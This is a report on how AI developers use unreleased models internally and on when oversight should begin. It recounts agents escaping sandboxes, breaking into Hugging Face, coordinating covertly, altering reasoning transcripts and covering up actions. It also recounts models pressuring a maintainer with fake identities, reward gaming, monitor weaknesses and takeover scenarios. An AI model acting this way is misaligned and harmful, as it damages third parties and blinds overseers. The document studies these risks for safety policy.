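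Differences this small may be partly noise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The interval is almost 7 points wide, which is more than the average gap at Anthropic. Two Anthropic models scored on the same tests are probably easier to tell apart than this interval suggests. Averaging over seven months also removes some of the noise, so a gap of 1.6 points on one day is much weaker evidence than Brinton's average.

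The index also covers only part of what models do. Much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers, which may not reflect more complex work (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Companies can also tune their models to benchmarks. METR's estimate of how much progress had sped up was lower when it included other developers' models. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

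Even so, the internal scores affect how fast AI appears to be improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who saw only the public models could explain them by a single jump at Mythos, with progress otherwise at its old rate. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule that out. dprkay is less sure about the details and finds that a jump plus a smaller increase in the rate of progress fits the data quite well.

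In a more recent comparison, Lifland notes that Kaplan's post gives the internal model a score of 186.3, while Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released on 9 November, has 179.4. The difference of 6.9 points is about the same as the improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and equals almost three months of progress at 28.8 points a year. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic's system card gives Mythos 5.2 only 177.1, although it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. That discrepancy of 2.3 points is a third of the 6.9-point gap, and may arise because the two documents weight the benchmarks differently.

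The December figure is larger than Brinton's average, but it is for a single day. In March the gap was probably about 8 points, so these numbers don't show that the gap is widening.

### What ends the period

A developer's sole control of a system ends when the developer releases the weights or someone steals them. Competitors' systems and open-weight models do not end that control, but they make it matter less because other people can use them to do similar things.

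Revenue gives developers a strong reason to release a model. An unreleased model costs as much to train as a released one but earns no revenue. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power, so a company that withheld its best model for a year could fall behind rivals that sold theirs.

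A rival that builds an equally capable system gains no control over the first developer's system, but it gives customers an alternative, which adds to the pressure to release. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University trained a model of the same size and published it. OpenAI withheld the original weights for about two more months, but during that time anyone could download a similar model.

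Open-weight models usually lag behind closed ones. In spring 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly eight to ten months behind the best closed ones on benchmarks with private questions, and four to six months behind on public benchmarks. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure is probably more accurate for real work. The lag was shortest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and had grown since.

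This lag starts when the closed model is released, so it doesn't include the time the model spent in internal use. If a model is used internally for fifteen weeks, as in the case of Mythos Preview and Fable 5, and open-weight developers need another nine months to match it, the developer's staff will have had that level of capability for just over a year before anyone can download an equally capable model.

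A follower can shorten the lag through distillation, which means sending the leading model many questions and training its own model on the answers. It can't do this while only the developer's staff can use the leading model, so the prospect of distillation gives developers a reason to delay release. Companies also distil their own models, which can give the public some of an internal model's abilities before the model itself is released. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's Opus models improved so quickly in 2026 partly because the company could train them on the outputs of its larger Mythos models.

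A leak can give more people access to a model than its developer intended. In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA models, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. Meta had already given up sole control by sharing the files, but after the leak it could no longer choose who else had them. If only the training method leaks, others can build a similar model, much as when a rival catches up, but the developer still has the only copies of its own.

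### What makes it longer

Preparing a model for the public takes time. According to Patel, the work includes building classifiers and user interfaces, setting up secure deployments with cloud companies, dealing with lawyers and the press, and training the model for general uses. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before launching it. A developer can skip some of this work when releasing a model to a few vetted partners, which may help explain why Mythos Preview reached the Glasswing companies two months before the public got Fable 5.

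Governments can delay public access to a new AI system. A US government order kept Fable 5 from the public for nineteen days, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

A shortage of chips can have the same effect, because serving the public takes far more running copies than serving a few thousand employees. If a service has 200 million users and one in a thousand is waiting for text at any moment, it needs 200,000 running copies. The training cluster in the earlier example could run at most 230,000, and a quarter of that cluster, at realistic efficiency, could run only about 11,500. A developer without enough chips has to wait for more, offer a smaller model, or set a price that keeps most people away.

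Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and other subjects, expects release to become less attractive to the leading company. As AI speeds up research, the company gives up more progress on its next model for each week its engineers spend on a release. Customers want a model that can make slides and animated videos, but a company that mainly uses AI to build better AI has little need for those skills. Patel also thinks AI is probably only a year or two from automating some office jobs from start to finish, and a company whose public releases visibly eliminate jobs may fear a stronger political reaction than one that does its research privately.

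Patel argues that the benefits of release also shrink, because a company could earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling somewhat more of today's AI. This is harder to accept, since the company needs today's revenue to buy the chips for reaching superintelligence. But it may be able to earn that revenue by selling a model only slightly better than its rivals' and keeping anything stronger for its own research. The argument is therefore more convincing for a developer with a large lead than for two developers in a close race.

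The lag at Anthropic shows little sign of growing so far. The December gap equals about three months of progress, and Fable 5 came out three and a half months after staff began using Mythos Preview.

### Models that may never be released

Some employees of the leading companies now question whether new models should still normally be released to the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on more than two dozen sources who knew about debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

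The sources gave two main reasons. During reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at gaming their rewards, which can include bypassing safety restrictions when that earns a higher score. They also write out less of their reasoning, and the most advanced ones sometimes hide it or misrepresent it, which makes problems harder to notice. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems. Several employees feared executives would put profit before safety.

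An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pre-training for a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson, as Mills quotes them, denied that the debate is taking place.

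The sources are anonymous, and Mills gives no measure of how much more powerful the internal models are. In Kaplan's figures from ten days later, Anthropic's internal model is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2, which looks more like an ordinary upgrade than a new kind of system. But a benchmark score may be a poor guide to how hard a model is to control, and a research version can have strengths that don't show up in an average. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years.

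One proposal is for companies to keep their best models to themselves and sell products based on them for business, science and mathematics. Whether this ended sole control would depend on what customers could ask for. A mathematics service that accepted any problem from anyone would let customers set the model's tasks, though only in one subject. If the company instead chose the problems and sold the finished proofs, it would still decide everything the model worked on, and its sole control could last as long as nobody stole the weights.

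## What developers do with a system before release

A model may do a great deal of work for the company that trained it long before the public can use it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to its developer. They expect it to become more common. Researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has, so a company whose models can do research gains a lot by keeping the best ones to itself. They think companies may never release some systems.

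### How internal use differs from public use

Stix and colleagues describe three features of internal deployment: weaker safeguards, privileged access and privileged application.

An internal model may lack the safeguards of the public version. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that it had run Claude models in security tests without the monitoring and classifiers it uses for the public. An internal model may also have wider permissions. Benzinga (2026) reported that Claude now writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems.

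Privileged access means that only a company's staff, and sometimes its other AI systems, can use a model. OpenAI had a research prototype that was more capable than its public models and that it never meant to release (OpenAI, 2026). Only people and programs inside the company could give it tasks, and most outsiders first heard of it when it took part in a break-in.

Privileged application means using the model for especially valuable jobs, above all AI research. Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025. In April 2026, Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, made the code about 52 times as fast, according to Tom's Hardware. If even a small part of that gain carries over to real training runs, the company can do more training with the same chips.

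In 2025, Stix and colleagues knew of no public evidence on whether companies ran internal systems with incomplete guardrails, so they called it only plausible. Several companies' disclosures in 2026 settled that question.

### Useful work behind closed doors

Some of what developers do with unreleased models benefits everyone. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Mills mentions in the Axios report. Other mathematicians can use the proof without access to the unreleased version of Claude behind it.

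Security work benefits more directly from the delay before release. According to SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, Mythos Preview found thousands of bugs in commercial software. If a developer releases such a model to everyone at once, attackers and defenders start looking for the same flaws on the same day. A developer that searches for flaws before release can report them and give software makers time to fix them. OpenAI did this on a small scale in July 2026. Its models found several vulnerabilities in a program the company used internally, and OpenAI reported them to the vendor.

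Safety testing also has to start before release, while the developer can still retrain the model or hold it back. But to learn the most a model could do in an attacker's hands, the developer has to let it attempt dangerous tasks. A model that refuses them will look less capable than it is, so the most informative tests are often those with the fewest safeguards.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

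The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company adds that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

Coding is also only part of research, but Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that eight times the code still implies more than twice the output per researcher, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. A common economic formula illustrates such an estimate by treating research as the product of coding and everything else, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. If the two are equally important, both powers are one half, and eight times the code with no change in anything else gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research.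 If coding has a weight of only one third, the result is 2 times. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

Asking people directly gives less reliable numbers. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 2 as of March 2026 and by 1.3 a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people misjudged how much AI helped them. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the safety research group Redwood Research discusses Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure. Read literally, the figure would mean that AI helped staff as much as fitting four hours of work into each hour, which Redwood thought very unlikely.

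In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR judged the evidence inadequate. It found that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also found that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully.

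METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 supported this conclusion, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any important field. Some of this evidence was available only because Opus 4.6 was already on the market. The absence of public reports is not evidence of low risk for a model that has never left the company.

The next Risk Report, in August, had a similar problem. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. A private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under 2 times, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section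 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's October assessment went much further than these reviews. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed around 15 employees and studied the company's data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. The evaluators then compared the growth of Anthropic's scores on its capabilities index since October 2025 with the growth between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives the main results:

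| Estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's index scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration that began in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for around 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors helped start it. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR they saw "signs of life".

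The 80% figure is the hardest of these numbers for an outside reader to assess, because Anthropic redacted the reasoning behind it. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but the analysis of bottlenecks is also redacted. The index scores are easier to assess, and they depend partly on unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and adding the newest internal models raised it to 1.9.

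Anthropic had reason to be interested in the answer. Its chief executive called on the industry to slow down on 12 September, while METR was working at the company (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI helps each researcher by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used in 2022, now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons roughly as follows:

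- Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, and only algorithms have sped up. For the total to rise from two units to four, algorithms must now contribute three. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three.
- Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two are equally important, output grows with the square root of labour, so two to three times the output requires four to nine times the labour.
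- Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from internal models, which is surprisingly close to the calculated result. But that result depends heavily on the starting assumption. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as METR estimates for all developers, the first two steps of the calculation give a labour gain of about 3.2 times. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain.

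Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI progress reaches double the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to it, provided AI is plausibly the cause. The company told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that it already has.

### Means, motive and opportunity

An AI that does a large share of a company's research needs access to the company's computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether such systems could misuse that access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally.

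METR looked for the ability to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards).

The agents had considerable technical skill. In METR's tests, the strongest could handle tasks that would take a person more than two working days, and they finished in hours some software projects that would have taken people weeks. Their judgement was much worse, and one chapter of 80,000 Hours' podcast episode about the findings, *Landmark new METR report* (2026), is called "Brilliant idiots in data centres".

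Evidence of agents' motives came mostly from their ordinary work. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents cheated, overstepped their instructions or otherwise misbehaved. An agent might start a rogue deployment just to get more computing power and score better on its task.

An agent's opportunity to misbehave depends on how closely people watch it. Companies sometimes let agents act without asking a person to approve each step, and their monitoring had gaps that agents could exploit. METR also drew on the work of a red-teamer (a specialist who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) who had spent three weeks inside Anthropic.

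METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March 2026, but could not have made them robust. A serious investigation by the company would probably have shut them down. METR expected agents to become substantially better at this within months.

The pilot had lenient terms. A company could withdraw without anyone finding out, and could remove non-public details. METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. These concessions would tend to make the companies look better, so they are no reason to doubt the worrying findings, but they make it hard to tell whether one of the four companies was much worse than the others.

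### The attack on Hugging Face

Four months after METR's assessment period ended, OpenAI's models broke into another company during an internal test of how well they could attack computer systems. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased research prototype. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks and left off the classifiers that normally block dangerous activity.

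The test machines had no direct connection to the internet. The models used a large amount of computing to look for a way out, and found one through a previously unknown flaw. They then guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, so they broke into its servers and took solutions from its database. They also used four accounts on other online services without permission. OpenAI believes the models were "hyperfocused" on passing the test, and has found no sign of a wider aim.

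OpenAI's security team saw unusual activity on the company's network, but by the time it contacted Hugging Face, staff there had already detected the intruder and begun containing it. The attackers had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events.

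Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing which AI was responsible. It could hardly have recognised the prototype involved, because nobody outside OpenAI had seen it. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. On 28 July it said it had shut down the prototype, encrypted it and cut off its own researchers' access.

Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk then investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI and found that roughly 700 agents had taken part. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they coordinated through an unauthorised shared message board, described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and together achieved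 things that none could have managed alone. Fortune reported that agents had been passing notes to one another for months beforehand.

The coordination troubles people worried about rogue deployments more than the break-in does. OpenAI had asked the models to attack computer systems, so their skill at it was no surprise, but they organised without being asked. The agents had shown what METR calls means, motive and opportunity in a single episode, although the companies stopped them after noticing what was happening.

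OpenAI responded by tightening controls on its research computers, accepting that this would slow its work. It also planned more automated security testing and closer monitoring of models' written reasoning. The new measures did not prevent another escape, and OpenAI then paused training in September.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July, citing the attack as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful models on the government's orders. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that developers would have to report only certain serious events, and only those "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began in a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

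Anthropic made similar disclosures. In July it announced that Claude models had hacked three companies during its own tests. It has also said that Claude Mythos 5, in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, invented false identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. In a third case, Claude was working on an internal statistics project when, without being asked, it got around a paywall to download vote counts from the state of Georgia. The project was not an attack exercise, so Anthropic cannot attribute this behavior to a test that rewarded breaking in.

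### Two accounts of the safeguards

OpenAI says it left out the safeguards because they would have spoiled the measurement. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded that its production guardrails would have identified the agents' activity as unsafe. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company also accepts responsibility for models that only its staff use.

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, of the think tank GovAI, are less satisfied. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," Chan told reporters in Washington on 29 September (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He said that models inside the companies have not necessarily been through much safety testing, and that the companies had not deployed internal safeguards. He thought this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but didn't name one. He also doubted whether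 the safety tests that companies publish reflect how they use the models.

The day before, the two had published a paper on automated AI research with co-authors who included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, so they are not hostile outsiders. The companies' disclosures also support much of what the two said. If OpenAI's production guardrails would have caught the attack, OpenAI had a working safeguard that it wasn't using in its most dangerous test.

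OpenAI's explanation is reasonable for safeguards that block a model's actions, since blocking them keeps testers from seeing what the model can do. It is much less convincing for monitoring, because alerting staff when a model leaves its test environment does not lower the model's score on anything OpenAI meant to measure. Gioino reports that OpenAI did have some monitoring in place, but it failed to flag what the agents were doing.

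Better monitoring may not be enough. Manning said that the agents had tried to hide what they had done and alter the transcripts of their reasoning, and Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the records "super, super unreliable". In a separate three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified the fixes.

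## The argument that oversight matters most before release

A safety check at release would have missed one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it. METR had warned of this gap eighteen months earlier, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). A powerful AI system can endanger people who never use it, even while it is still inside the company. Testing before sale, as with crash tests for cars and clinical trials for drugs, makes sense when the main danger is to the customer.

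METR described three ways an AI system could cause harm before release. Someone could steal the weights, or employees could secretly misuse the system for their own ends. The system could also pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside machines, possibly during training. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens must have strong security long before anyone uses their results, and METR wanted the same for AI. METR considered testing before release necessary, but not sufficient.

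Together with the facts about who holds the weights, METR's points give the following argument:

1. While one organisation holds every copy of a system, it can inspect, change, stop or delete the system completely.
2. Publishing the weights, or losing them to a thief, ends that power for good.
3. The developer already uses the system, so harm can begin before release.
4. Outsiders see only what the developer shows them.
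5. The developer's interests can differ from the public's.

According to this argument, oversight that starts at release comes too late. Whether that is right depends on what the overseers are trying to do, since the deadline for stopping a model may differ from the deadline for detecting damage it has done.

### The off switch before and after release

A developer may be able to shut a model down after release, as the Fable 5 recall showed. If the developer offers it only as a service, an inspector who arrives a month after release can still ask for a complete shutdown.

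But a shutdown does more damage by then because customers have built the model into their work, and rivals may have trained on its answers. Before release, a shutdown mainly disrupts the developer's own research. Even that can be expensive. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. It said its higher security standards had caused great cost and delay.

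A developer can stop every copy of a system that runs only on its own machines, but it has to notice a problem first and may not act in time. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI designed its new monitoring tools to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run. The models could therefore keep running for an hour after the tools detect a problem. At 50 tokens a second, one copy writes 180,000 tokens in an hour, and 700 copies, about as many as took part in the Hugging Face attack, write 126 million.

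### Losing the weights for good

The factual premise about published or stolen weights is hard to dispute. METR adds that training is less reversible than use. A company can end the risks of public or internal use by stopping that use. But once the weights exist, someone could steal them even if nobody is running the model, so the risk of theft begins well before release.

The more serious objection is that keeping the weights private achieves little. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that other countries can match the leading models within months, so restricting access gains a few months at most. They would rather spend money on defences that work no matter who builds the dangerous model, such as security testing for hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic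 DNA.

A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to repair flaws first. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on unreleased models, calls this time an "adaptation buffer". Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, as they think evaluations before release, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. They mainly object to governments relying on restriction as the main defence, since a single leak or a cheaper training method could undo it.

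A simple calculation shows why the permanence of publication matters even if rivals soon catch up. Suppose that waiting another month costs the public W in lost benefits. Suppose also that a month of further testing has a probability p of revealing a fault that the developer could fix now, but that would cause harm H if the weights were already public. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

p × H > W.

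As testing goes on, p usually falls, and at some point the developer should publish. With a hosted service, the developer can withdraw the model when a fault appears, so H includes only the harm done before then, and waiting stops being justified sooner. H is also smaller if a rival has already published an equally capable model, because many of the same harms are possible anyway.

### Whether harm begins before release

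*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the main argument for concentrating on what happens after release. They compare AI with electricity and the internet. In each case, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations slowly change their habits to use them. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric power because owners first had to redesign them around production lines. A survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but their use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its deployment, and that regulators are right to concentrate on how people use it, with some exceptions such as transparency requirements for developers.

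AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Even if the claim is true of the economy as a whole, it doesn't describe AI companies, which can give a new model to most of their staff in a day. This internal use is already deployment, at an organisation that knows how to use the product. In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of adoption. An agent that leaves its test environment can do the same.

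Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust an AI system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. A system that took instructions too literally, or lacked common sense, would fail early and be redesigned. The first weeks of Claude Mythos Preview are a useful test of this idea.

Anthropic was worried enough about the model's abilities to hold a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, before giving an early version to its staff on 24 February 2026. The model passed, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a few dozen significant incidents during the internal use that followed, nearly all involving early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and contact the researcher in charge. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. When a researcher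 asked it to end one evaluation, it ended everyone's evaluations of that kind, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another time, it published internal code that the user had meant to keep private.

Anthropic admits that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first began using these versions. Its automated tests did not imitate long sessions on networked computers well, and the trouble occurred in those sessions. Anthropic believes the model was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. It changed the training several times in response, and says the final version is much better.

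This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the model misbehaved and the company corrected it. But the model didn't have to prove reliable in unimportant work first. It went from a one-day review to wide use inside a leading AI company, which discovered the faults during that use.

Other developers have had similar surprises. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on one task for a long time. In limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught, so the company paused access and built new tests. In August, Meta disclosed that a model still in development had hacked a third party's system, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). An independent testing company had misconfigured the test, which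 left the model with internet access.

These cases show that harm can begin before release, but not that most of it does. The damage so far has been small compared with what fraudsters or careless users could do with a model available to hundreds of millions of people.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders may see too little of a new model even when its developer publishes a lot about it. Anthropic published a system card of well over 200 pages for Mythos Preview, a model it wasn't releasing to the public. But Anthropic chose what to include and when to publish, and the card came out six weeks after staff began using the model.

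As far as participants in a forum thread, *joanv's Shortform*, could tell, Anthropic published its February Risk Report on the same day it gave Mythos Preview to its staff. The most capable model in the report was Opus 4.6. Anthropic's policy requires a report to cover an internal model when the company determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. One participant thought Mythos Preview clearly posed such risks, but acknowledged that this may not have been obvious on the first day. Either way, a reader of the report would have learned nothing about the most capable model then in use at the company.

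A different objection is that releasing a system is the best way to inspect it. Narayanan and Kapoor give two examples of faults that seem obvious in hindsight. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected anyone to go beyond a handful of turns. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Longpre makes the general point in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*. About a billion people use these systems, in dozens of languages, and a company's testers probably don't include a fluent speaker of each.

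Numbers alone give users a large advantage. If a fault appears in a fraction r of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Suppose a fault appears once in a million conversations. Anthropic's monitoring found early versions of Mythos Preview clearly covering up what they had done during coding sessions at most at about this rate. A test of 100,000 conversations would have only a 10% chance of showing the fault, and testers would need about three million conversations for a 95% chance. A public service with 200 million conversations a day would produce about 200 cases daily. Testers can improve their odds by choosing situations likely to provoke the fault, but they have to think of those situations first.

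Users don't find everything, however. Few people would recognise a cover-up in their own conversation, and Anthropic found its cases by having software search the records. The public version may also have safeguards that the internal one lacks, and customers can't give it access to an AI company's training code. Public use is better at revealing faults that depend on unusual people and requests, and internal use those that depend on unusual permissions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* similarly concludes that, since the most worrying behaviour appeared only in monitored internal use, companies still need to evaluate systems before deployment but should rely more on deploying in stages and monitoring closely.

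Secrecy leaves the public less able to protect itself, even when nothing goes wrong. METR gives the example of an image generator without safeguards that can make a convincing photograph of any scene. People who know it exists can be suitably suspicious of photographs, but if only its developer knows, anyone who misuses it has a better chance of fooling the public.

### Developers' own reasons for care

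Developers have good reasons to keep their models under control. An agent that deletes evaluations or leaks code harms its own company first. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this evidence and the Hugging Face attack as reasons for a two-week pause in some of the company's training, but nobody outside OpenAI could have known that a pause was needed.

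Narayanan and Kapoor think that market forces often reward this kind of care. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had the best safety record and became the leader. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they add that regulators helped by threatening to revoke licences, and that it is easy to tell whose car caused a crash. Social media companies faced weaker pressure, because social harms are much harder to trace to one company's product.

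Companies may take less care with internal AI systems because the harm these systems do can be hard to trace. Hugging Face, for example, didn't know whose models had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. Stix and colleagues identify another reason. A company makes its public models safe partly to protect its reputation and keep its customers, and these incentives are weaker for a model that no customer uses.

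A company can also guard carefully against its own losses and still do too little to protect everyone else. Suppose a precaution costs 10 million dollars and prevents expected harm of 30 million, of which 5 million would fall on the developer. Society would gain from the precaution, but the developer would lose 5 million by taking it. AI Frontiers applies this reasoning to security. Strict measures slow research and may put off talented staff, while fixes to shared software help rivals as much as the company that pays for them. If a company waits for a serious breach before it invests, it may be too late to build good protection.

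The argument assumes only that the developer's interests can differ from the public's, not that the developer is acting in bad faith. The objection about self-interest helps explain where those interests differ. They are closest when a model threatens the developer's own systems, and further apart when the danger is to other people or when being careful means falling behind competitors. The law firm CMS's commentary, *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, suggests that American law largely leaves the release decision to the company, which may find it hard to withhold a model under pressure from shareholders and competitors.

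### From one model to its successor

The argument so far concerns harm that people could notice and try to repair. Some writers also fear that a developer's temporary lead could become lasting power held by an AI system or a few people.

Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, describes the first possibility in *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026). He simplifies an AI takeover to two steps:

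1. A developer uses a new model internally, where it does AI research and helps to build a more capable successor.
2. The developer releases the successor to the public. If the successor is able and inclined to take over, it does so. If not, it becomes the new internal model, and the process repeats.

The disaster happens after release, but its cause comes earlier, when a model that does most of the research has great influence over its successor's goals. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the same group, a system called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, which does not share human goals. By December the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5. Humanity survives until 2030, but the last good opportunity to intervene came years earlier.

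Lifland doubts that a safety check at release could catch such a successor. The successor might deliberately behave well in tests, or outmanoeuvre people who wanted to hold it back. Competition would push the company to release such a useful product. Even if the company didn't release it, the AI might escape, or someone might steal it.

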